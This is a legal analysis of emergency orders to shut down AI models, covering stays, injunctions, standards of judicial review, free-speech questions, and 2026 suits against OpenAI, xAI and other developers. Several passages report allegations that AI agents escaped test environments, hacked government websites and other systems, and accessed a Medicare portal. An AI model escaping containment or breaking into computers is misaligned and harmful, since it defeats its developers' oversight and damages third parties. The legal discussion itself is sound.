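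6. **Within a day of the order**, officials hand over any remaining unclassified evidence. For classified evidence, they provide an unclassified summary or let a lawyer with a security clearance read it.
7. **Within ten days**, someone who took no part in the decision holds a hearing, with live witnesses if honesty is in dispute. The agency has to justify the order. A decision follows within five days, and the order lapses if there is none.

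*Ralls* and *Hesai* directly support giving the company the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer it, and *Barchi* supports a prompt later hearing. The automatic lapse goes beyond what the Supreme Court has required, but without it, an agency whose order is already in force has little reason to hurry. A company with a dangerous model could exploit the lapse by dragging out the hearing, so any delay the company causes should extend the deadline.

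## Asking a court to suspend an order or to impose one

A hearing within ten days doesn't help a company much if its customers will have left within five, so a company that can afford the lawyers will often ask a judge to suspend the order while the dispute continues. Private groups, and officials who have no power to issue an order themselves, instead ask a judge to stop the system. In both situations, the judge has to decide before anyone has fully tested the evidence.

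### The company's request

The leading case on stays concerned a Cameroonian man who wanted to remain in the United States while a court reviewed his deportation. In *Nken v. Holder* (2009), the Supreme Court restated the four factors a judge must consider:

1. Whether the applicant has made a strong showing that it is likely to win on the merits.
2. Whether it will suffer irreparable harm without a stay.
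3. Whether a stay would substantially injure others with an interest in the case.
4. Where the public interest lies.

The applicant has to persuade the judge. The first two factors matter most, and the last two merge when the government is the opponent, because judges treat the government's interest as the public's.

Section 705 of the Administrative Procedure Act lets courts postpone a federal agency's action, or preserve the parties' rights, "to the extent necessary to prevent irreparable injury". Judges apply the same four factors under it. Section 705 does not apply to export controls, so a company challenging Commerce's June 2026 letter would have needed an ordinary injunction. A stay suspends the order itself, but since *Trump v. CASA* (2025) a federal injunction should normally protect only those who sued. If the legal technology firm that sued over the June letter had won an injunction,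 Anthropic's other customers might have stayed cut off.

Before going to an appeals court, a company must normally ask the agency for a stay, unless that is impracticable. An agency that has just declared an emergency will almost always refuse, so the company's lawyers can send the request and prepare the court papers on the same day. Judges sometimes grant an administrative stay, which suspends the order for a few days while they read the papers. A company can get one without showing much about the merits, but it can't count on one in a safety case.

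### What counts as irreparable harm

Harm is irreparable if winning the case later would not make up for it. The D.C. Circuit held in *Wisconsin Gas Co. v. FERC* (1985) that the harm must be "both certain and great", and that a loss the company could recover later counts as irreparable only if it threatens the existence of the business.

An AI developer usually can't recover its losses from the federal government, which helps its case for suspending an order. In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), the Supreme Court gave weight to the fact that landlords might never recover rent lost under a federal ban on evictions. But judges in Washington have often also asked whether the loss is large relative to the business. A developer with tens of billions in revenue would survive a shutdown costing $20 million a day, which would ruin a start-up within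 weeks. The large developer therefore needs evidence of more than a temporary drop in earnings, such as dated cancellations from customers who have signed with a competitor.

The government may also argue that the company caused part of the loss itself. The government could have argued this in June, when Anthropic switched its models off for everyone. A company in that position should have a sworn statement ready from an engineer explaining why it could not cut off fewer users.

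Judges should also be sceptical when officials say that winning the case later will undo all the harm. In *Nken*, the Supreme Court reasoned that deportation is not always irreparable, partly because the government said it helped deported people return if they won their cases. In 2012 the government told the Court that this assurance had been inaccurate.

### Why the public interest often decides safety cases

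In 1986 Judge Richard Posner proposed a formula for interim injunctions in disputes between private parties. Adapted to a company that wants a stay, it is:

P × H(company) > (1 − P) × H(public)

P is the chance that the order is unlawful. H(company) is what the company would irrecoverably lose if the court refused the stay, and H(public) is the harm the public would suffer if the court granted it. The court should grant the stay if the inequality holds.

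Suppose, with invented numbers, that a final ruling is 60 days away and the shutdown costs the company $20 million a day, or $1.2 billion in all. If leaving the model online would cause expected harm of $10 million a day, or $600 million, a stay is worthwhile when P is above one-third. If the expected harm is $180 million a day, P has to exceed 90%, which few companies can show in the first week. *Nken* is stricter than the formula when the public has little to lose, because it still requires a strong showing on the merits.

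The formula also overstates the company's case because it counts harm to the public only if the order turns out to be lawful. Criminals using a dangerous model do the same damage even if the agency relied on the wrong statute. A judge who believes the danger is real therefore has a reason to refuse a stay even if the order looks legally doubtful. In 2026, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend one of the Pentagon's orders against Anthropic.

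Courts have still blocked some emergency measures. The Supreme Court let a lower court's ruling against the eviction ban take effect during a wave of COVID-19, and it suspended the vaccine-or-test rule although OSHA expected the rule to save thousands of lives. In both cases the majority thought the agency had probably exceeded its powers, and did not accept the danger as a reason to leave the measure in force. A developer therefore has a better chance of a stay if it can argue that the statute doesn't cover its model. Judges can decide that from the text, whereas siding with the company in a dispute over test results would require them to trust its engineers over the government's.

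### xAI in Minnesota: the cost of waiting

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had to meet much the same test to block a Minnesota statute on "nudification" tools as it would have to block an emergency order. The statute bars companies from letting users generate realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts that the original photo did not show, with penalties of up to $500,000 per violation.

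Minnesota's governor signed the state's ban on AI "nudification" on May 7, 2026, and it was to take effect on August 1, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt* (2026). xAI sued on July 27 and asked for interim relief two days later. On July 31 Judge Donovan Frank refused a temporary restraining order. He wrote that such a delay in seeking relief "suggests that harm is not immediate", as quoted in AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. But he agreed to fast-track his review, as Reuters reported in *Elon Musk’s xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI ‘Nudification’ Ban* (2026), and heard argument on August 19.

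On September 4 Frank also refused a preliminary injunction, mainly because of the delay. He found no irreparable harm and said "without hesitation" that the balance favoured the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. xAI had said it would suspend features for Minnesota users because it feared the fines. Frank weighed this against the financial and psychological harm to people in the fake images, MPR News reported in *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). He called the constitutional issues complex and did not decide who was likely to win.

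That omission is the weakest part of the ruling. The Supreme Court has held since 1976 that losing free-speech rights "for even minimal periods of time" is irreparable harm, so a judge can hardly decide whether xAI was being harmed without asking whether the law probably violates those rights. In Techdirt's *Judge* (2026), Mike Masnick made a similar criticism and pointed out that the law applies even if the person in the picture consents. Frank's approach has some merit, though, because if xAI had sued in May, he could have held a full hearing before the law took effect, with no need for an emergency ruling.

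The ruling stood for four weeks, until October 2, when the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, blocked the law while xAI's case continues. xAI had disputed the finding that it delayed, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). But the appeals court's one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), so it is impossible to tell whether the judges rejected that finding. They may have thought the delay mattered less than the free-speech claim, since the Eighth Circuit generally treats a likely violation of speech rights as enough to satisfy the other factors.

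A developer that wants to stop an emergency order usually has no speech claim this direct, so it should assume that delay will count heavily against it. It doesn't get three months' warning, and the time runs from the day the order arrives. If it spends six weeks negotiating with the agency before it sues, the government will cite that delay against it. A short letter on the first day, objecting to the order and asking the agency for a stay, would at least show that the company treated the order as urgent.

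### When the government asks for the halt

The leading case on preliminary injunctions is about whales. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, wanted to restrict the Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California because the noise could injure marine mammals. The lower courts had accepted a "possibility" of irreparable harm. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a possibility was not enough. Anyone who wants a preliminary injunction must show:

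1. That it is likely to win on the merits.
2. That it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction.
3. That the balance of hardships is in its favour.
4. That an injunction is in the public interest.

The Navy said it had trained with sonar in those waters for 40 years without a documented injury to a marine mammal. The group disputed how much that proved, because injured whales can die unseen. The Supreme Court didn't have to settle that dispute, because it thought the Navy's need for realistic training plainly outweighed the risk to the whales, even if that risk was real. It therefore removed the two restrictions the Navy was contesting.

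Some agencies used to face an easier test. After Starbucks fired several workers who were trying to unionise a café in Memphis, the National Labor Relations Board asked a judge to order their reinstatement. The judge asked only whether there was reasonable cause to believe that Starbucks had broken the law and whether an injunction would be "just and proper". In practice, any legal theory that wasn't frivolous could satisfy the first part. The Supreme Court rejected this approach in *Starbucks Corp. v. McKinney* (2024). Unless Congress clearly says otherwise, an agency has to satisfy the *Winter* factors like anyone else, and the judge shouldn't defer to its preliminary view of the facts.

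Congress set a different test for the Federal Trade Commission. Judges must weigh the equities and consider the commission's likelihood of ultimate success, and courts have generally not required it to prove irreparable harm. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the Attorney General seek an injunction against a company that violates it, but sets no special test for granting one. After *Starbucks*, a judge would probably apply all four factors, even to a company that had ignored a shutdown order. The sponsors would have to write a quicker test into the bill if they wanted one.

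When even a few days is too long to wait, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order, and can do so before hearing the other side if irreparable harm would occur first. The order can last up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for good reason.

State courts have their own rules, which matter because Florida and a group of nonprofits have both gone to state courts to try to stop frontier AI development.

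| Who is asking, and where | What they have to show | Help from the law | Security for the defendant's losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agency, federal court | The four *Winter* factors | Only where Congress has provided it | None |
| Florida's attorney general, Florida court | Substantial likelihood of success, irreparable harm, no adequate remedy in damages, and public interest | Courts have presumed irreparable harm when a government enforces its police power | The judge can waive it |
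| Private group, California court | Likelihood of success, weighed against the harm from granting or refusing the injunction | None; California has a presumption for some government plaintiffs | Normally required |

### Florida's motion against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026, accusing the company of misrepresenting how safe ChatGPT is and of harming children. OpenAI moved the case to federal court. Florida called the move an attempt to delay, according to Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026). In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026).

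On September 28 Uthmeier asked the circuit court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wants the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and to bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT. He also wants OpenAI to stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, collecting young children's data without parental consent, and prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

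Florida bases its request to halt development on public nuisance, an old legal claim against conduct that endangers or obstructs the community. It calls OpenAI "the greatest public nuisance ever created by the hand of man", as quoted in Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026). As evidence of danger, the motion cites the Hugging Face breach, an attack on the RubyGems coding service, attempted hacks of US government websites, and an agent's access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal. It also cites warnings from inside the industry. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September, had written of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". About 1,300 AI industry employees had signed an open letter calling for enforced slowdowns if necessary.

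OpenAI replied that it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards. It also said it would work with Florida on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

Florida's requests about children and safety claims are the strongest on the merits, because they follow from the conduct it originally sued over. If OpenAI misleads parents, a judge can order it to stop. Public nuisance is a less certain basis for stopping research. Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected it in 2021 as a way to hold a drug company liable for opioids, reasoning that nuisance law was not meant to regulate how companies make and sell lawful products. Other courts have been more receptive, and Florida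 can argue that hacking other people's computers is closer to a traditional nuisance than selling pills.

The presumption in the table may spare Florida from having to prove irreparable harm in full, but relying on it would be unwise for an order this large. Florida's best evidence is the Hugging Face breach, which involved a model that OpenAI was still testing, so the danger came from development. But a judge could respond with a much narrower order, such as one requiring OpenAI to test hacking agents only on computers with no outside connection. If released agents caused some of the other incidents, a ban on building new models would not stop those agents. Florida also has to explain what the attacks on a coding service and an Australian portal mean for people in Florida.

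OpenAI could object to Florida's delay, as Minnesota did to xAI's. Florida waited 119 days after suing to ask for an interim order, while xAI waited 83 days after the Minnesota law was signed. Florida has the better excuse, because it spent part of the summer contesting the move to federal court and filed its motion within about three weeks after the case returned to state court. OpenAI also did not disclose the Hugging Face breach until July 21.

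The pause in training makes the balance of hardships unusual, because an injunction during the pause would burden OpenAI little but also prevent little. As with the weedkiller DCPA, the company can end its voluntary pause whenever it likes. A judge reluctant to ban development could accept a written undertaking from OpenAI to give Florida, say, 30 days' notice before restarting, so that the court could hear evidence about the danger before it returned.

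It is harder to say what an order for "third-party approved safety guardrails" would require. An injunction has to tell the defendant in reasonable detail what it may not do. Somebody would have to choose the third party and decide what it should test, and a county circuit judge has no technical staff to help with either. Eight other states that sued OpenAI in October face the same difficulty. They want a court to bar self-improving models unless the company can ensure they are aligned with human values, but there is no accepted test for that.

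### Four nonprofits against five developers

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. The groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, as Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

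The plaintiffs rely on California's unfair competition law, which lets a plaintiff sue over business practices that violate other laws. The alleged violation here is again public nuisance. The complaint alleges that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's use of their property, such as computer systems. As evidence, it describes models that escaped test environments and attacked government websites. Meta declined to comment, and the other four companies did not immediately respond. The news reports mention no separate motion for interim relief, and filing a complaint does not by itself require the companies to stop what they are doing.

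A private plaintiff can sue under the unfair competition law only if it has lost money or property. In 2023 California's Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet that requirement by spending staff time on a threat to its mission, as long as it did not spend the time on the lawsuit itself. The four nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harms the companies threaten, so they may meet this first requirement.

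Later ones look harder. California judges can decline to grant relief under this law when granting it would require them to do a regulator's job, and supervising research at five of the world's largest technology companies comes close to doing so. The defendants will probably add that California has already legislated on frontier models, in SB 53, and chose reports and fines over a ban. The nonprofits can answer that SB 53's requirement to report catastrophes does not give companies permission to cause them.

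A private plaintiff could fail to get interim relief for lack of money, even from a sympathetic judge. A California court that grants a preliminary injunction normally has to require such a plaintiff to provide security for the defendant's losses, in case the injunction turns out to be wrong. If halting new models cost the five companies a combined $50 million a day (an invented and probably low figure), a one-year halt would cost about $18 billion, which no advocacy group can guarantee. Florida, by contrast, can ask its judge to waive security.

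An order stopping five developers would reduce the danger more than an order stopping one, because users and researchers could not simply move to the next company. But an order against every new model would also block small, harmless ones and safer replacements for models already in use. The defendants would say that the order leaves Chinese developers free to continue, which the Trump administration has given as a reason not to regulate heavily.

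### Do executives' own warnings prove imminent harm?

Both cases rely on statements by people in the industry. The nonprofits quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4, and Musk, who said in 2023 that AI could lead to "civilization destruction". Florida's motion says OpenAI's leaders "have asked the government to tie them to the mast" and argues that they have themselves endorsed the injunction.

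A court can normally use a company's statements against that company, so Amodei's estimate is evidence against Anthropic but only weak evidence against Meta. These statements make it difficult for a defendant to dismiss the danger as science fiction or to deny that it knew of the risk. Nobody could seriously dispute that the harm they describe would be irreparable.

They are much weaker on timing. Amodei's estimate has no date and does not concern a particular model. If his 25% were spread evenly over 20 years (he did not say this) and a trial were two years away, the chance of disaster before the trial would be about 3%. An order against some developers would remove only part of that risk. That chance is frightening for an outcome of this size, but it does not make the harm "likely" in the sense *Winter* requires. California's test is more favorable to the nonprofits because a judge there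 weighs the harm on each side and can consider its scale, though the judge would still want evidence of a real threat. Christiano's warning is more useful to Florida because he put the danger in the near term, but "meaningful risk" could mean a chance of 2% or of 40%.

The warnings are also weaker evidence than Florida hopes that OpenAI would welcome an order. An executive can sincerely want every company to slow down and still object to slowing down alone, since competitors would take the customers and the danger would remain. OpenAI made roughly this argument in its reply to Florida. The nonprofits' suit is less open to the objection because it names five companies, but it doesn't cover their other competitors.

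A dated internal forecast about one model would be far stronger evidence than any interview. If a developer's staff had reported a one-in-three chance that agents from the next training run would escape their test environment, a judge would have a probability, a cause and a date to consider. Plaintiffs can demand such documents once a case is under way, but collecting them usually takes months. Government lawyers who expect to seek an urgent injunction should therefore use any investigative powers they have to get the documents before suing.

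## How closely judges examine the agency's reasons

After ruling early on a stay or an injunction, the court still has to decide whether the order is lawful. By then both sides have filed full arguments, and the judge has the administrative record. If the order falls under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the judge must answer three questions, giving the agency more leeway on some than on others.

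| Question | How much leeway the agency gets | Example from an AI shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Does the statute grant this power? | Very little | Does "imminent" include harm that is a year away? |
| Does the evidence support the finding? | A lot, especially for scientific predictions | Will criminals be ready to attack payment networks within four months? |
| Did the agency explain its choice? | A lot on the choice itself, but it must give reasons | Why shut the model down when it could block attack code? |

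Bolinder (2026) argues that judges must decide whether the agency had the authority to act before they ask whether it acted arbitrarily. Otherwise a court might uphold a sensible order that no law allowed. The APA's ordinary court review doesn't apply to export control letters like the June 2026 letter, so a company challenging one may be able to contest only the agency's authority, apart from any constitutional claims.

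### Who decides what "imminent" means

From 1984 to 2024, the Supreme Court's *Chevron* ruling required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law even if they would have read it differently. The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now find the best reading themselves. But the Court noted that the APA still requires them to review an agency's factual findings and policy choices deferentially.

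Suppose Congress lets an agency shut down a model that poses an "imminent" danger and doesn't define the word. The agency thinks it covers harm expected within a year, and the developer thinks it means a few days. Under *Chevron*, the agency might well have won if a year was a reasonable reading. Now the judge decides what the word means, probably after looking at how courts have read it in mining and pesticide law. If the judge settles on three months, the agency still gets leeway in predicting whether an attack will come within that time.

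Some questions mix law and prediction, such as whether a 5% chance of an attack within three months makes the danger "imminent". In the 1940s the Supreme Court sometimes deferred to agencies on mixed questions, including whether newspaper sellers counted as "employees". *Loper Bright* described that practice as inconsistent and left its future unclear. An agency should therefore state its forecast separately from its reading of the statute, so that a judge who rejects the reading can still rely on the forecast.

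Congress can give agencies some of the leeway back by telling them to define a term or by using flexible words such as "reasonable". The proposed AI Kill Switch Act tells the agency to define which systems and companies it covers, so judges would probably respect a reasonable rule on the disputed $500 million revenue test. The bill also excludes "structured testing" but doesn't delegate the meaning of that term in the same way, so a court would decide for itself whether the exclusion covers the Hugging Face breach.

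An agency's reading of a law can also persuade a judge, though the judge doesn't have to follow it. The reading carries more weight if the agency adopted it around the time Congress passed the law and has kept to it since. A reading that first appears in an emergency order has neither advantage. An agency with a new AI power should publish how it interprets "imminent" early, before it has a particular company in mind.

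### An old emergency power put to a new use

Judges are even warier when officials claim to find a very large power in an old law. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the president "regulate" imports, among other things, during a declared emergency that originates mainly abroad. President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used the law to impose tariffs of at least 10% on imports from every trading partner. For a time, the total rate on most Chinese goods was 145%.

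In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held six to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that a tariff is a tax, that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and that none of the nine verbs in the statute's list of powers covers raising revenue.

Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which officials need clear permission from Congress before they exercise a power of vast economic and political significance. The government argued that emergency laws should be exempt because Congress writes them for unforeseen events. Roberts disagreed, quoting a 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". He found it telling that no president had previously used IEEPA for tariffs in the law's half-century.

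Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of his opinion, so the passage on emergencies is not binding precedent. Three other justices thought the ordinary meaning of the words was enough to decide the case, and three dissented. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) describes the justices as split into three camps across the majority and the dissent.

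A developer fighting a purely domestic shutdown might still find more than three votes for applying the doctrine. Justice Kavanaugh's dissent, which Justices Thomas and Alito joined, argued against applying it to foreign affairs, but all three had voted to suspend OSHA's vaccine-or-test rule, a domestic emergency measure. They would probably be less sympathetic if a developer challenged an export control letter.

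Still, the doctrine is a risky main argument for a company. An order against one model is tiny compared with tariffs that the government expected to cut the deficit by $4 trillion. Arguing that the statute's words don't cover the model is safer, because six justices accepted that kind of argument in the tariff case.

Judges have reason to be suspicious of a new use of an old law when the law lacks the safeguards that the new use needs. Congress exempted export control from most APA procedures with foreign trade in mind, but the June letter also stopped Americans from using a product. Still, judges shouldn't treat every first use as suspect. Officials rarely use emergency powers, and a long period without use can mean that they were careful. The Secretary who suspended the diabetes drug phenformin was also using his emergency power for the first time.

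### Predictions that nobody can check yet

The strongest case for trusting an agency's predictions comes from leaded gasoline. By the early 1970s scientists knew that lead was poisonous in high doses and that cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air. They could not isolate the harm done by lead from cars, because people also absorbed lead from food, some children ate old paint, and lead in the blood is the same whatever its source. In 1973 the EPA required refiners to cut the average lead content of gasoline to 0.5 grams per gallon over five years. The law let the EPA act if emissions "will endanger" public health, which the agency took to mean a significant risk of harm.

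The manufacturers said the EPA needed proof of actual harm. Two of the three judges who first heard the case agreed. Environmental Law Reporter's *D.C. Circuit Voids EPA Plan to Lower Lead Content of Gasoline* criticised their ruling for demanding "a high quantum of proof". The full court reheard the case and upheld the rules five to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). Judge Wright pointed out that a hurricane can endanger a town that then escapes unharmed. An agency whose job is to prevent harm has to act before the harm occurs, so its finding needed only a rational basis in the evidence.

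In *Ethyl*, Wright gave "great deference" to the EPA's reading of "will endanger", which a court could not do after *Loper Bright*. But he also thought the reading was correct, and his treatment of the evidence doesn't depend on deferring to the agency on the law.

The Supreme Court went further in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would not harm the environment, although no permanent storage site existed. The D.C. Circuit struck the rule down, and the justices unanimously reversed that decision. McChesney (1983) notes in *Vermont Yankee Revisited* that this was the second time they had reversed the D.C. Circuit over this rule. Justice O'Connor wrote that when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers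 of science, a court must generally be "at its most deferential". It helped that the NRC had discussed the uncertainty openly and made pessimistic assumptions elsewhere in its estimates.

A forecast that a model will escape its developer's control is a prediction of this kind. Judges can't run the tests themselves, and if they insist on proof, they may get it only after a disaster. They can look more closely at the evidence on ordinary questions of fact, such as whether an agent has already entered another company's servers.

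The main objection is that AI agencies haven't earned the same trust. The NRC's staff knew reactors well, while a developer's engineers may know far more about a model than the officials restricting it. Before it acted, the EPA had also published three reports on the health effects of lead, held hearings in three cities and answered public comments, all steps that an emergency order skips. Deference can also protect a complacent agency, as it did in *Baltimore Gas*, where the agency had assumed the danger would not arise.

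Judges could reasonably compromise by giving the agency's forecast more leeway in the first days of an order and less at each renewal. They can excuse a rough estimate from an official who had one night to assess a model, but the agency should have a better one after 90 days with access to the developer's logs.

### Reasons given at the time

An agency with good evidence can still lose in court if its written reasons are incomplete. In 1977 the Department of Transportation required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seatbelts, expecting about 60% to get airbags. By 1981 manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, mostly a kind that owners could permanently detach. The department's road safety agency, NHTSA, scrapped the requirement, reasoning that spending about $1 billion might now bring little benefit.

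In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court found that NHTSA, the federal auto safety regulator, had acted arbitrarily when it repealed its rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts. NHTSA's concern was that carmakers would install belts that people could detach, but it did not discuss the obvious alternative of requiring airbags. All nine justices agreed that this omission was arbitrary, though they split five to four over NHTSA's reasoning about the belts.

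*State Farm* remains the leading statement of arbitrary-and-capricious review. An agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts and its choice. It normally fails if it does any of the following:

- It relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.
- It entirely ignores an important aspect of the problem.
- Its explanation contradicts the evidence it had.
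- Its conclusion is too implausible to put down to expertise or a difference of opinion.

Pierce (2026), in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making*, calls this a "demanding version" of a duty that courts have enforced for over a century. It allows for uncertainty. NHTSA was free to doubt surveys in which automatic belts had more than doubled seatbelt use, since the drivers were not typical. But instead of just citing "substantial uncertainty", it had to explain the evidence it had and, normally, why it was acting before looking for more.

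Officials would repeat NHTSA's mistake with airbags if they issued an AI order without considering a milder measure that the statute itself mentions. Under the Kill Switch Act, for example, a Secretary who ordered a full shutdown would have to explain why suspending particular accounts wouldn't be enough. The explanation can be short, such as that attackers are opening new accounts faster than the company can close them. Officials don't have to discuss every conceivable alternative.

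The agency must also give its reasons when it issues the order. In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), managers had bought preferred shares in their company while the commission was considering plans to reorganise it. The commission found no dishonesty but refused to let them convert those shares into stock in the new company. It based this refusal on rules of fairness that it wrongly thought courts had already established. The commission then argued in court that its long experience with reorganisations justified the decision, but the Supreme Court would not consider a reason that the order had not relied on.

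On its second try, the Securities and Exchange Commission used its own experience to justify the same result, and the Supreme Court upheld the order in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* in 1947. A developer that wins because the agency gave poor reasons may therefore gain only a little time.

Suppose Commerce restricts a model because of a jailbreak, and a week later the model's agents break into a bank. Government lawyers can't use the break-in to defend the original order, but Commerce can issue a new order based on it. The proposed FRONTIER Act would make it harder to issue a second order on the same facts, because it bars a repeat provisional order.

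The Kill Switch Act doesn't require written reasons, which could hurt the government. Courts let an agency explain its original reasons more fully, but not replace them. If officials wrote nothing down when they issued the order, a judge will struggle to tell whether a later explanation expands on their original reasons or was invented afterward.

### TikTok: one month at the Supreme Court

The government's attempts to restrict TikTok show how much a statute written for the purpose can help. In 2020 President Trump used IEEPA to prohibit certain dealings with the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance. Federal courts blocked the prohibitions before they took effect, because IEEPA exempts personal communications and informational materials. A president who used the same law against a language model would probably face the same objection.

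Congress then passed a law that named TikTok and banned it starting January 19, 2025, unless ByteDance sold it. TikTok and some of its users challenged the law in May 2024, according to the Federalist Society. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | The law passes, with 270 days before the ban |
| May 2024 | TikTok and some users sue in the D.C. Circuit |
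| Early December 2024 | The D.C. Circuit upholds the law |
| December 16 | TikTok and the users ask the Supreme Court for an injunction |
| December 18 | The Court agrees to decide the whole case |
| January 3, 2025 | Both sides finish their written arguments |
| January 10 | The justices hear the case |
| January 17 | All nine uphold the law |

The Supreme Court decided the TikTok case in 32 days, but the D.C. Circuit had taken about seven months. TikTok kept operating throughout because Congress had delayed the ban. A developer under an emergency order would be shut down for the whole period unless it won a stay. At $20 million a day, the figure in the earlier invented example, a seven-month shutdown would cost about $4.2 billion. But faster review can reduce the quality of the ruling. Gorsuch complained that the justices had had "a fortnight" to resolve the case and called his own observations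 tentative.

TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand its users' data because it had better ways of spying. The Court gave "substantial deference" to Congress's prediction that China might. The prediction only had to be a reasonable inference from substantial evidence, even if China had not yet demanded the data.

A government lawyer defending an AI order would quote that passage, but it helps an agency less than it helped Congress. Congress acted after officials had spent years investigating TikTok and negotiating with it, whereas a Secretary might issue an order overnight. The justices also decided the case without relying on the classified evidence, so officials can't count on secret material to make up for a weak public record.

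The ban had little practical effect at first. TikTok went dark but came back almost at once, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025). Trump returned to office the day after the ban began and repeatedly postponed enforcement.

### Is shutting down a language model a restriction on speech?

TikTok's main claim was that the ban violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Judges test a restriction on speech in one of two ways:

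- **Strict scrutiny** applies if the government targets speech because of its content. The restriction must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and most fail.
- **Intermediate scrutiny** applies if the reason has nothing to do with content. The restriction must serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied to the TikTok law. It then used intermediate scrutiny, because protecting users' data from China was unrelated to what people posted. That test did not require the government to choose the least restrictive option. The Court stressed that its ruling was narrow and that a law aimed at any other speaker would need separate analysis.

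The first argument that a model shutdown restricts speech is that users have a right to receive information. A leading chatbot has more users than the 170 million Americans on TikTok. Developers can also argue that they make editorial choices when they train a model to answer in some ways and not others.

Some shutdowns might face strict scrutiny. If officials shut down a chatbot because it explains how to make a pathogen, they are acting on the content of its answers. The Court considered the TikTok law content-neutral partly because the company could not escape it by changing what appeared on the app, whereas a developer could often escape an AI order by making the model refuse certain questions.

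The opposing argument relies on *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986). New York had closed an adult bookshop because prostitution was taking place there, and the Supreme Court held that the closure raised no free-speech issue. By the same logic, officials who stop an AI agent because it breaks into computers are acting against conduct, even if the same model also writes essays. A model's output also may not be anyone's speech, since no person chose the words. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined to hold at an early stage that a chatbot's output was speech, although she let the company rely on its users' right to receive it.

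*Arcara* is the better guide when the danger is hacking or loss of control, but a poor one when the danger is what the model tells people. Even then the government could win, because preventing a pathogen attack is a compelling interest. It would have difficulty showing that a full shutdown is narrowly tailored, since that would stop millions of harmless conversations to prevent a few dangerous ones. Officials would have to show that blocking only the dangerous answers had failed or would take too long.

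Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could get into court before a final order only by bringing a constitutional challenge, so even a doubtful speech claim could be useful. A company whose real objection was that the government's tests were wrong would have a strong incentive to present its case as one about free speech.

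## How emergency orders go wrong and how they end

By the time a court rules on an emergency order, the damage may be impossible to undo. The 1989 ban on Chilean fruit cost growers and exporters hundreds of millions of dollars that they never recovered. An oil refinery that the government closed for 60 days in 2021 never reopened under its owners. Emergency orders can also last far longer than first declared. An electricity emergency declared for 90 days in 2025 was still in force 18 months later. Anthropic has also accused the Pentagon of using security powers against a critic.

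### A mistake nobody pays for: Chilean fruit

On March 2 and 7, 1989, according to the Justice Department, an anonymous caller told the US embassy in Chile that fruit bound for the United States would contain cyanide. The FDA held incoming fruit over a weekend, then released it and stepped up inspections. In Philadelphia, inspectors picked out odd-looking grapes, and a laboratory reported traces of cyanide in two of them. On March 13 the FDA refused entry to all Chilean fruit, forced the withdrawal of fruit already in distribution, and urged shops and consumers to destroy what they had, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania in *Balmaceda v. United States* (1992).

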